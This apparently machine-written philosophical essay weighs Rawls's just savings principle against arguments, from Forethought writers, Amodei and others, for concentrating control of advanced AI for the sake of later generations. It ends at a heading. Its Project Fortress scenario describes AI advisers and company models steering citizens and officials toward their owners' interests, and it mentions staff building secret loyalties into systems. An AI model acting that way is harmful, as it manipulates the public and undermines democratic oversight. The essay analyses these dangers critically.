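# Rawls's just savings principle and the case for concentrating control of AI for future generations

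## Rawls's principles of justice and the question about AI

The just savings principle requires each generation to save a fair share of what it produces for its successors until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation need only preserve those institutions. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), which he wrote as an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. The principle bears on AI because some writers think a small group should control the most advanced systems for the sake of later generations, or that such control would do little harm because most of the people it affects have not been born. Rawls recognised a duty to future people and also defended political equality among the living, and he specified which takes priority.

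*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines what such control might look like. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. AI systems start improving AI systems, and Apex's rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into one classified programme, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military procurement, infrastructure and the redistribution of income, while most citizens use limited consumer versions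 of the technology. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a company called Paradox 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The proposal fails after the council's models forecast economic collapse and citizens' AI advisers, mostly Apex or Paradox products, argue for the merger.

In Hadshar's story, nobody cancels an election and the US economy triples by 2035, but most citizens have lost any real say over the systems that now settle public questions. Suppose we add to her version that the citizens object, and the council's leaders reply that people born in the next century will be far better off because nobody slowed the project down.

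### What counts as concentrated control

Control of AI is concentrated when one person, company, government or small group decides what the most capable AI systems do, without effective checks by others. So a government laboratory with the best model in the world does not have concentrated control if an elected legislature can find out what the model is doing and stop it, and neither does a company that courts and regulators can overrule.

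Other definitions are stricter. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives the extreme case three components: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Concentrated control does not require entrenchment. Some of its defenders expect it to be temporary, and a definition that included entrenchment would rule out their view from the start.

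Stead and Hobbs also separate economic power from political, military and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe). By their figures, Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Such concentrated markets make concentrated control easier to achieve, but they do not amount to it while governments can still regulate the companies.

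### The original position

Rawls works out which principles are just by asking which ones people would agree to if they could not tailor them to their own case. In this imagined situation, which he calls the original position, people choose behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, wealth, talents, religion, aims in life or temperament. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, and they know that they want more rather than less of the things that are useful whatever their aims: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls points out that a man who knows he is rich might find it rational to call welfare taxes unjust, while a man who knows he is poor would probably take the opposite view. Neither man could argue this way behind the veil. Nobody could bargain either, because nobody would know which terms favoured them, so the reasoning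 of one person picked at random can represent everyone's.

The parties also do not know which generation they belong to. Rawls is careful to say that this is no assembly of everybody who will ever live. The parties are all alive at the same time; they just do not know when that is. (This creates a difficulty about saving, because contemporaries could agree to save nothing, and he adds further assumptions to deal with it.)

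Someone behind the veil does not know whether she sits on the Project Fortress council, lives under it in 2035 or is born a century later. She has a reason to want a say in case she is alive in 2035, but also a reason to want the benefits the leaders promise in case she is born later, so the veil alone does not defeat their reply. Rawls thinks she would refuse to decide as a utilitarian would, by adding up the gains and losses, because she has no reason to accept an enduring loss for herself merely to raise the total. She would want certain things guaranteed first.

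### The two principles and the fair value of political liberty

On Rawls's account, she would choose two principles. The first gives every person an equal claim to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" that is compatible with the same scheme for all. This wording comes from *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001), a late restatement in which he corrected what he saw as mistakes in the earlier book. He lists the basic liberties, which include freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of association, the integrity of the person, the protections of the rule of law, and political liberties such as the right to vote and to take part in politics. He explicitly leaves out any right to own means of production, so Apex could not claim that its ownership of a powerful AI system has the same standing as a citizen's vote.

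The second principle deals with social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects of reaching offices and positions, whatever class they come from. The difference principle requires that inequalities be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The difference principle can allow large gaps in income and wealth. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, compares three policies. The first gives the worst-off and best-off groups 3 units of income and wealth each, the second gives them 4 and 6, and the third gives them 5 and 12. A society may adopt the third, provided it doesn't infringe the basic liberties, because the worst-off have more under it than under the other two. Project Fortress might also pass this test. If the tripled economy leaves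 the poorest Americans better off than any alternative would have, they have no complaint under the difference principle about the fortunes of Apex's shareholders.

Rawls treats the political liberties differently from all the others. His first principle guarantees their "fair value", which means that citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated must have roughly an equal chance of influencing government policy and attaining positions of authority, whatever their economic and social class. He added this guarantee to answer an old objection, made by Marx among others, that equal rights in a modern democracy are merely formal because everyone may vote but the rich usually control political life.

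Rawls limits this guarantee to the political liberties. He decides against extending it to religion because society would then have to spend more on people whose faith calls for pilgrimages and cathedrals than on people whose faith requires little, and he expects that to lead to deep religious controversy, if not civil strife. Politics also has what he calls "limited space", so people with greater means can combine to shut everyone else out of political decisions, whereas building a cathedral for one faith does not stop people of another from praying. His remedies are mostly about money: public funding of elections, restrictions on campaign contributions, more even access to the media, and inheritance laws that keep property widely spread.

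In Hadshar's story, Project Fortress destroys the fair value of political liberty, although it leaves everyone's right to vote unchanged. By 2035, systems that Apex and Paradox executives control draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options, and filter both the council's briefings and the public's news. A citizen who is as able and as interested in politics as one of those executives has far less chance of affecting what happens. Campaign finance rules would do little to help her, because the executives' advantage no longer depends on donations.

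A defender of the project might point out that every government puts a few people in charge, and Rawls allows this. His second principle covers differences of authority as well as income, so a minister or a factory manager may give orders that others must follow. But in the constitutional regime he describes, lawmakers hold office for limited terms, answer to the electorate, and must eventually give way to a firm majority, by constitutional amendment if necessary. A nine-seat council could meet these conditions, but the project's council does not, because nobody outside it can see enough of what it does to correct it.

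### The ranking

Rawls puts his principles in what he calls a lexical order, after the way a dictionary orders words. Every word beginning with A comes before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. In the same way, a higher principle must be satisfied before a lower one counts at all, so no amount of success lower down can make up for a failure higher up. With just savings included, the order is:

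1. the basic liberties, including the fair value of political liberty
2. fair equality of opportunity
3. just savings
4. the difference principle

Picchio states this order outright. Rawls implies it in his final statement of the principles, which puts the basic liberties ahead of the whole second principle, puts fair opportunity ahead of the difference principle, and then requires society to benefit the least advantaged "consistent with the just savings principle". Saving limits only the difference principle. The 2001 restatement omits savings from the wording of the second principle, which Picchio finds curious, but Rawls still discusses saving in that book, and it would be odd to read the omission as giving saving a higher priority.

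The order of Rawls's principles rules out some bargains that many people would find tempting. Rawls imagines citizens who are willing to give up certain political rights for significant economic returns, and says his principles forbid this kind of exchange. One of his later examples is even closer to the AI case. He says a society may not deny certain groups the political liberties on the grounds that those groups might use them to block policies needed for growth and efficiency.

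There are exceptions. A society may restrict a basic liberty for the sake of liberty, and if the restriction leaves some people with less liberty than others, it must be acceptable to those who have less. Rawls illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Passengers on a ship let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do, and Rawls grants that plural voting might be perfectly just if government were like that. But the argument for it has to show that the people with fewer votes get greater protection for their other liberties in return. The leaders of Project Fortress could try to argue this way, but they would have to address the liberties of the citizens now living under them, and so far they have only offered a benefit to other people.

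Rawls also assumes reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society could run effective political institutions if it had the will to do so. He concedes that a lexical ranking cannot, in general, be strictly correct, and offers his own as an approximation that holds under certain special though significant conditions. Anyone who wants to override the ranking in an emergency will start from these concessions.

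### Unequal wealth and unequal power

Because the principles are ranked, two complaints about Project Fortress need different answers. Suppose a low-paid citizen objects that the council is putting money that could have gone to her into new power stations and laboratories. Her complaint is about her economic share, so it falls under the difference principle, which is the lowest of the four and ranks below just savings. If the amount saved is fair and the higher principles are satisfied, the council may properly tell her that part of what the country produces has to go to later generations.

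Suppose she objects that she has no say in what the council does. Her complaint falls under the first principle, which takes priority over the just savings principle, so the council cannot answer it by repeating what it told her about the power stations.

In practice the two kinds of inequality occur together. Rawls observes that political power "rapidly accumulates and becomes unequal", that those who gain an advantage can use the state and its laws to keep it, and that universal suffrage is too weak to counteract this. Hadshar describes an AI-specific version of this. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. That reason disappears if AI companies supply nearly all government revenue. So a fortune made from AI can satisfy the difference principle and still violate the first principle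 if it gives its owner political influence that other citizens cannot match.

The leaders have not necessarily lost the argument. The rule Rawls states most plainly is that economic and social advantages cannot compensate for infringements of basic liberty, but someone speaking for later generations may reply that much more than their standard of living is at stake, perhaps whether they exist at all or have any liberties of their own. Rawls agrees that the living owe something to those generations. The open question is whether a duty to people not yet born can justify unequal political power among people now alive.

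## The case for concentrating control of AI for the sake of later generations

The leaders of Project Fortress could make four arguments for keeping control. One is based on how many future people there could be, and another on how few of them any living electorate could represent. The leaders could also argue that a small group would make the future about as good as a large one would, or that sharing control would lead to a dangerous race. Economists and philosophers developed most of the ideas behind these arguments for other purposes, and several would object to this use of their work.

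### The argument from numbers

1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives.
2. If humanity survives, far more people will live after us than are alive now.
3. So the best policy is nearly always the one that does most for later people.
4. Concentrated control of AI would do more for later people than shared control would.
5. So a small group should control the most capable AI, even if people now alive lose their say.

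The premise of equal weight goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He held that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from the universal point of view", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). The only difference he allowed was that our effects on later people are less certain.

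The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey turned this idea into a rule for policy. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". He assumed that there is a highest level of enjoyment an economy can provide, which he named bliss, and said that a nation should save enough to reach it or get ever closer. Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between bliss and present enjoyment. John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple explanation of the rule. Spending an extra pound brings a little pleasure now but delays the approach to bliss by a fraction of a year, and the loss from the delay depends on how far the nation's enjoyment still falls short of bliss.

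Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. He gave bliss a score of 8 and a life on £200 a year a score of 3, so a family that spends £200 is 5 units short of bliss. He put the value of its next pound at about a sixtieth of a unit. Multiplying the £300 it saves by a sixtieth gives 5, which equals the shortfall, so under the rule the family should save 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

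The American economist Kenneth Arrow got an even higher figure. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, assumed an economy that lasts for ever, in which output is a fixed fraction α of capital and whatever people do not consume becomes new capital. The answer then depends on a number θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (If θ is 1.5, a 1% rise in consumption makes the next unit worth about 1.5% less.) If nobody discounts the future, the best plan has consumption growing at the rate α/θ. Capital grows at the rate sα, where s is the fraction of output saved. Consumption and capital have to grow together, since otherwise the society would either run out of capital or pile up capital that nobody ever benefits from. So:

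sα = α/θ, and therefore s = 1/θ

The required saving rate does not depend on the productivity of capital. The few available estimates of θ are 1.5 or less, so Arrow concluded that equal treatment of all generations requires each one to save at least two thirds of its output. The same calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses figures from the economics of climate change. With θ at 1, a return on capital of 5% a year and a discount of 0.1% a year on later welfare, the best saving rate is 98%.

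Arrow thought a saving rate of two thirds was already an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He didn't dismiss equal treatment, but he concluded that people have obligations to themselves as well as to everyone else, so a generation may give its own welfare extra weight. He tentatively suggested discounting later welfare by about 1% a year. If capital returns 5% and θ is 1.5, that discount lowers the saving rate in the same model only to 53%.

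Ramsey and Arrow wrote about consumption and did not discuss who should govern. But someone who accepts their starting point can argue that the living may also have to give up political influence. If equal concern for later people could require us to live on a third of our income, it seems odd that it could never require us to give up a share in decisions about AI, which many people would miss less than the lost income. This is the strongest form of the argument from numbers, and I don't think the size of the sacrifice alone refutes it, because a utilitarian can accept that morality is demanding.

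The argument's weak point is the claim that concentrated control would benefit later people. A large future population multiplies harms as well as benefits, so if concentrated control made the future even slightly worse, the same reasoning would rule it out. Ramsey also assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. The leaders of Project Fortress would have to assume something similar about themselves and their successors, and the number of future people is no evidence for that assumption.

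### The argument from representation

A critic of the project might say that everyone alive should at least have a vote on something that affects everyone. *AGI and World Government* (2026) contains a reply to this objection. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and written by William MacAskill, the philosopher who coined the word "longtermism", and Hadshar, who imagined Project Fortress.

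They consider what happens if one project is first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the project could pull so far ahead that it becomes a world government in all but name. They ask who should run it, and they prefer a coalition of democratic countries to a global democracy. The part of their reasoning that concerns the long term goes roughly as follows:

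1. Most beings with moral status are future beings, and neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them.
2. What a wider electorate adds for the long-term future is moral diversity, a greater range of moral views among those who decide.
3. Replacing a single ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people raises the number represented by eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive raises it by about one.
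4. So global democracy adds little for the long-term future that a coalition of democracies would not already provide.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from a single ruler to 100 million people is a gain of eight orders, and going from 800 million to the world's 8 billion is a gain of one. (Starting from 300 million, the gain is closer to one and a half.) Counted person by person, the first move adds 100 million people and the second adds 7.2 billion, which is 72 times as many. Counting in powers of ten therefore makes sense only if the range of views is what matters, since the second person may add a great deal to that range and the billionth adds almost nothing. MacAskill and Hadshar do have this range in mind, because they want a diversity of moral views so that at least some of the people deciding will be thoughtful and morally reflective. This doesn't address the complaint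 that a Nigerian whose country is outside the coalition might have, since she may hold exactly the same views as a Canadian and still want her own say.

The claim that future beings go unrepresented either way supports rule by a coalition less than it seems to. Suppose a trillion people will live after us. A global democracy would then represent about 0.8% of everyone, a coalition of 800 million would represent 0.08%, and a dictator would represent practically nobody. On this measure the coalition is hardly worse than global democracy, but neither is the dictator, and the authors think it extremely important to avoid autocracy. Their argument separates the coalition from the dictator by counting orders of magnitude, with eight between the dictator and the coalition and one between the coalition and global democracy.

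They have two other reasons, which do not depend on future people. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and they worry that pushing for one could lead the country to go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

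One argument that several governments are safer than one uses a deliberately crude model. It assumes a 20% chance that the leader of any given democracy has authoritarian impulses. If four such leaders would all have to agree before the project could become autocratic, the chance that all four have those impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This treats the four leaders as independent, but authoritarian politics tends to spread between countries, so the real figure is probably higher.

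Forethought describes the note as work in progress, and the note calls its recommendations weakly held. It claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes a coalition more desirable than it would otherwise be, so a coalition could still be a bad idea overall. The coalition it recommends would be interim and would give countries outside it major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

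MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a voting rule that is a little awkward for anyone who uses their argument on behalf of future people. Each member country would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, so that no country could seize power by rapidly growing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. In their argument, future people are a reason not to worry much about global democracy, but under this rule a country would get no extra votes when those people arrived, even in large numbers. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

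### The argument from the quality of the future

If range of views is what matters, how many people does it take to supply it? This argument has an answer:

1. How good the future is depends largely on the values of its powerholders, the people with a real share in deciding how it goes.
2. A varied group of between 10,000 and a million powerholders would supply nearly all the moral insight and cooperation that humanity as a whole could.
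3. Beyond that size, each extra powerholder adds little and might be someone who wants to destroy everything.
4. So concentrating control in a group of that size would cost later generations almost nothing and might protect them.

Longtermists care about this because many of them think survival is only part of the problem. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that there is more room for improvement in how well the future goes if we survive than in our chance of surviving. The numbers come from several simple models in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*.

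One model has three kinds of powerholder, who bid for the resources of space at an auction. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing lives. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", who are most people, would be content with a pleasant life in our own galaxy. The easygoers push up prices nearby, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. The value of the future is therefore the bodhisattvas' share, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

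Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. If the powerholders include neither, the distant resources produce nothing. If they include at least one of either kind, the expected value is half of the maximum. Multiplying that half by the chance of getting at least one gives:

| Number of powerholders | Expected share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
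| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 8 billion | 50% |

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. The author multiplies rough guesses about how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, a good way of reflecting, and the right starting intuitions, and gets a range from one person in four to one in a million. Because of this uncertainty, and with rivals about as common, the benefits of adding powerholders continue up to roughly a million.

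A second model concerns moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons. The examples in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* include less poverty in distant countries and an end to factory farming. Suppose each powerholder values a unit of spending on such a good at a fraction m of a unit spent on a private project. If N of them each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worth making when N is at least 1/m. If m is one in a thousand, for example, the deal needs at least a thousand contributors. The author guesses that m could be anywhere between one in a million and one, so the gains again stop at about a million people.

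Powerholders might also improve each other's values. A dictator tends to be surrounded by people who depend on him and will not argue with him, and having ten to a hundred equals who will argue with him solves most of this problem. A larger group might also contain someone who develops a rare moral view that the others would come to accept. The author thinks that expanding the group beyond about 10,000 adds little of this second benefit, because a group of that size probably already includes someone who has instructed AI systems to look for good arguments in every moral view, including rare ones.

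Only one model includes a reason to limit the number of powerholders, which is the risk of "destroyers", people who would wreck the whole future if they could, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has about a 63% chance. The author guesses that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, and on that basis, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good.

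The models do not really support concentrating power in a million people, one in every 8,000 now alive, though a defender of concentration could argue that the other 7,999 can lose their political influence without harming later generations. In the bodhisattva and public-goods models, the benefits of including more people level off, but extra people do no harm, so there is no reason to exclude anyone. The destroyer model does provide a reason, but only if a single person could destroy everything alone, which the Forethought author thinks is rather unlikely. One vote among 8 billion would not give anyone that ability, and a good constitution would try to prevent anyone from having it, however many people held power.

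The author also treats powerholders as if they were as diverse as randomly chosen living people, but those who seize power together are usually much more alike. A council of laboratory executives and officials, with their staff and friends, might number 10,000 and have the diversity of a far smaller group. The author also leaves unfairness, illegitimate ways of taking power and the kind of person who tends to end up with it out of the models. The author assumes that the correct moral view gives equal value to each extra unit of resources, and suspects that dropping this assumption would favour more diversity. For these reasons, the author's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the range from the models. The author concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important.

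In an exchange over *How to make the future better*, one side says that a dictator probably won't have good moral views and will have nobody to trade with. A reader replies that a decentralised, competitive world might derail philosophical progress, which could deprive future people of far greater benefits. This is possible, but philosophical progress might also suffer under a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict.

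### The argument from safety and rivalry

This is the most conventional of the four arguments, and I think it is the strongest because it doesn't require an estimate of how many bodhisattvas there are.

1. Developers who are racing one another neglect safety, and so do countries.
2. A single project would end the race among western companies. By pooling their computing power, it would also widen the lead over China.
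3. A wide lead would leave time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.
4. If a dangerous system or a permanent dictatorship came first, every later generation might suffer for it.
5. So one project should control the most capable AI.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reviews the evidence. Most of it is reasoning about incentives, since nobody has tried such a project, and nearly every benefit has a corresponding drawback.

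Merging the western projects would reduce racing between them, but so could regulation. Competition also leads rivals to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling computing power might increase the US lead, but China might respond by centralising its own efforts, stealing more or blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If it was created to beat China, politicians might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if the US had time to spare. A single project would be easier to guard against theft, because there would be fewer security systems to break into and more government help, but it would also be a more tempting target.

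The effect on power is clearer. The project would have no western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would work closely with the US government, and its staff could more easily build a secret loyalty to one person into its systems. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would be policies that the people in charge could later drop more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

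Forethought judged in 2024, with a great deal of uncertainty, that centralising is probably net bad because it concentrates power. Its March 2025 update keeps that judgement, which rests partly on the researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. They say that someone who thinks AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology is more likely might reasonably weigh the risks differently.

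A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favourable to a monopoly. In it, MacAskill tentatively says that a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, is the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly, since being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. This does not quite reverse the 2024 researchers' conclusion, because they compared one western project with several, while MacAskill compares an international project with a purely American one, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. One of his main hesitations about the international project is concentration of power, which was the deciding concern for the 2024 researchers.

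As safeguards, MacAskill proposes that members agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and that all the founding members have access to kill switches for the datacentres. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. The most important decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Something like the reassuring multiplication of 20% by itself therefore applies to these decisions, but not to ordinary ones. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one nation from making all the decisions.

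In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, argues for keeping autocracies behind in AI. He expects AI to help build the next generation of AI, so whoever is ahead may become impossible to catch. He thinks an autocracy with such a lead could watch and control its people so closely that they could never overthrow it. He therefore wants to end sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and he wants the United States and its democratic allies to become strong enough in AI to contain autocracies.

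But he lists democracies as the next most serious danger after the Chinese Communist Party. Few people are needed to operate AI tools, so a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he worries that an automated army would have too few "fingers on the button". He also lists AI companies, though he finds this somewhat awkward to say. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could manipulate, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance can handle this risk.

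Amodei's argument supports a lead for democracies, which several companies under elected governments could hold between them. To justify a single project, someone would also have to show that the extra safety is worth the extra concentration of power. The 2024 researchers examined that question and tentatively concluded that it is not.

### Advocates and modellers

None of these writers says that a small, unchecked group should rule for the benefit of people not yet born. MacAskill comes closest, since he recommends a monopoly partly for the sake of the long-term future, but he wants governments to check one another within it. Amodei recommends that one group of countries dominate, as much for the freedom of people living now as for later generations. The paper that models moral diversity doesn't recommend concentration and only calculates when more diversity stops helping.

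People also call for central control of AI without mentioning future generations. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman wants to take AI away from "oligarchs" because, he says, his readers' jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. Whether nationalisation would concentrate control depends on who could overrule the officials running the companies.

Concern for the far future can also be a reason not to concentrate control of AI. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) responds to the worry that humanity could easily miss a very good future by proposing to adapt existing liberal institutions rather than create radically new ones.

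So a reader has to piece together the strong claim that later generations need a few people to be in charge. The weaker claim, that concentrating control would do later generations little harm, has more support in the literature. But the writers who come closest to making it are considering a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people or a very diverse group of thousands, not a nine-seat council.

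### The charge of self-interest

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks all this careful qualification misses the effect such arguments have in practice. In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) calls longtermism the main ideological instrument AI companies use to launder their reputations. She says it presents building AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and so encourages people to overlook the harm the companies are doing now.

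Much of Crary's evidence concerns who admires longtermism and who funds it. Elon Musk has said of his own businesses, "They are philanthropy." He called a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom "likely the most important paper ever written". The paper argues that reducing risks to human expansion into space should be our top moral priority. Musk also described MacAskill's 2022 book as a close match for his own philosophy. Technology fortunes also fund some of the research. Musk gave $14 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Crary describes as longtermist, and Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021.

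Crary also has a moral objection, in effect to Sidgwick's universal point of view. She thinks that someone who adds up welfare from no particular standpoint will miss injustices visible only to people who know the history of the institutions behind them. A forecast of vast digital happiness can then seem to justify almost anything done to people alive now. This is a serious problem for the argument from numbers, but it matters less for the argument from safety and rivalry, which would appeal to anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship, whatever they think about adding up welfare.

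Crary also doubts that language models will ever become agents and set off explosive progress. Developments since her talk count against this view. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he knows hand over almost all their programming to AI, which is already speeding up the development of new models. The owners of these systems gain nearly as much power whether or not the systems can step back and reflect on their reasons, as Crary thinks real agency requires.

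A longtermist can reply that the motives of an argument's admirers do not make it false, and that longtermists have produced much of the case against concentration, which weakens the charge that they give the companies cover. Forethought's researchers judged that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, and that preventing coups by small groups is especially important. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for the movement that longtermism came from, lists human power concentration among the neglected problems its members should work on.

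I think this reply answers the charge that longtermism as such is an apology for powerful people, but it doesn't show that powerful people will use longtermism honestly. A company can quote the finding that benefits level off at a million powerholders and leave out the author's guess that the real number is higher. All four arguments also depend on an estimate of what concentrated control would do for later people, and the group in control would be well placed to produce that estimate. In Hadshar's story, forecasts from the council's own models helped save the Apex merger. If the council defended itself by citing benefits to people born in the next century, it could use the same models to estimate those benefits, and none of those people would be alive to dispute the estimate.

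## What the just savings principle asks of each generation

Rawls thought that once a generation has done its part in building or maintaining just institutions, people born later have no claim of justice to a share of its income. Ramsey thought the living owed later people a good deal more, and the leaders of Project Fortress would have a stronger case if he were right.

### What a generation saves

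Rawls expects each generation to preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, keep its just institutions intact, and put aside a suitable amount of real capital. This capital includes machinery, education, and the knowledge, culture and skills that make just institutions and the fair value of liberty possible. A country therefore saves, in his sense, when it trains honest judges and teaches children how their constitution works, even if it builds no factories that year. If its courts and schools decay while it doubles its datacentres, it may not be saving.

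Picchio credits the philosopher D. Clayton Hubin with first pointing out that Rawls had neglected natural resources. Rawls later filled some of this gap in *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999), where he counts as savings the resources a society refrains from using and the technology it develops to conserve and renew nature's capacity to support people.

The difference principle can't settle how much to save. If a society gets richer over time, the poorest people in its history are the poor of its earliest generations, and nobody born later can do anything for them. Any saving by those early generations makes the worst-off people worse off. So if Rawls applied the difference principle across generations, it would require little or no saving, and society might never become rich enough for everyone to make effective use of their liberties. He therefore applies it only among people of the same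 generation and uses a separate principle for saving.

Rawls still sets the rate from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation, so a rate that only the rich could easily bear is unacceptable. The poor can save without buying shares, normally by supporting policies that hold back some of what the country could spend on them now so that the poor of later generations can live better.

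### The savings schedule

Rawls's rule is a savings schedule, which sets the fraction of its product a society saves at each level of wealth. People in the original position choose the schedule they would want every earlier generation to have followed. The rate starts low, rises as the society grows richer, and drops to zero once just institutions are secure. Picchio calls the periods before and after that point the accumulation stage and the steady-state stage, terms borrowed from Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries. Saving must add to the society's capital in the first stage but need only maintain what just institutions require in the second.

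Rawls never put numbers in the schedule. He thought nobody could define precise limits on the rate, at least for the time being, and he hoped only to rule out certain extremes. The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, the population stays constant, and each unit of new capital adds 4 units to the output of every later generation. "Output" means what remains after a generation has replaced its worn-out capital.

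| Generation | Condition of the society (invented) | Output | Required net saving | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor, with few schools and weak courts | 100 | 5% (5 units) | 95 |
| 2 | Less poor, with elections that the rich dominate | 120 | 10% (12 units) | 108 |
| 3 | Fairly prosperous, with reforms under way | 168 | 25% (42 units) | 126 |
| 4 | Just institutions secure | 336 | 0% | 336 |
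| 5 | Just institutions secure | 336 | 0% | 336 |

The first generation saves 5 units, which add 20 to the second generation's output. The second saves 12, which add 48, and the third saves 42, which add 168. The fourth generation still repairs its bridges and trains new teachers, but it has no duty to leave its successors richer than it is.

Saving also limits what a government can do for its current poor. The third generation produces 168 units but can consume only 126, and the difference principle applies to how people share those 126. Rawls imagines a government that taxes consumption to top up low incomes. It can keep raising the tax until either the country can no longer save the required amount or the tax damages the economy so much that the poor start to lose by it. At that point the minimum income is as high as justice requires.

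The accumulation stage ends when institutions are secure, whatever the level of output. If the third generation had already had just institutions, its required rate would have fallen to zero at an output of 168. Picchio notes a small change between the editions of *A Theory of Justice*. In 1971 Rawls let net saving stop once just institutions were firmly established, but in the revised edition he added that all the basic liberties must be "effectively realized". So a rich country with a good constitution may still be in the accumulation stage if many of its citizens can't use their rights, though it may need something other than more factories.

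It is less clear how much the fifth generation has to preserve. Suppose just institutions could survive on an output of 250. Could people let some of their capital decay and spend the repair money on themselves? Rawls says in one place that a society does its duty if it maintains just institutions and preserves their material base, which suggests they could. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* reads him as requiring people in this stage to leave at least the equivalent of what they received. The stricter reading fits his words better, since he says in *The Law of Peoples* that the existing stock of capital needs to be "maintained, or replaced".

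Rawls assumes a constant population for most of his discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and this assumption also matters. If the population doubled, the same schools and courts would have to serve twice as many people, and a generation that saved nothing on balance might leave its successors unable to keep their institutions going.

### Herzen, Kant and the first generation

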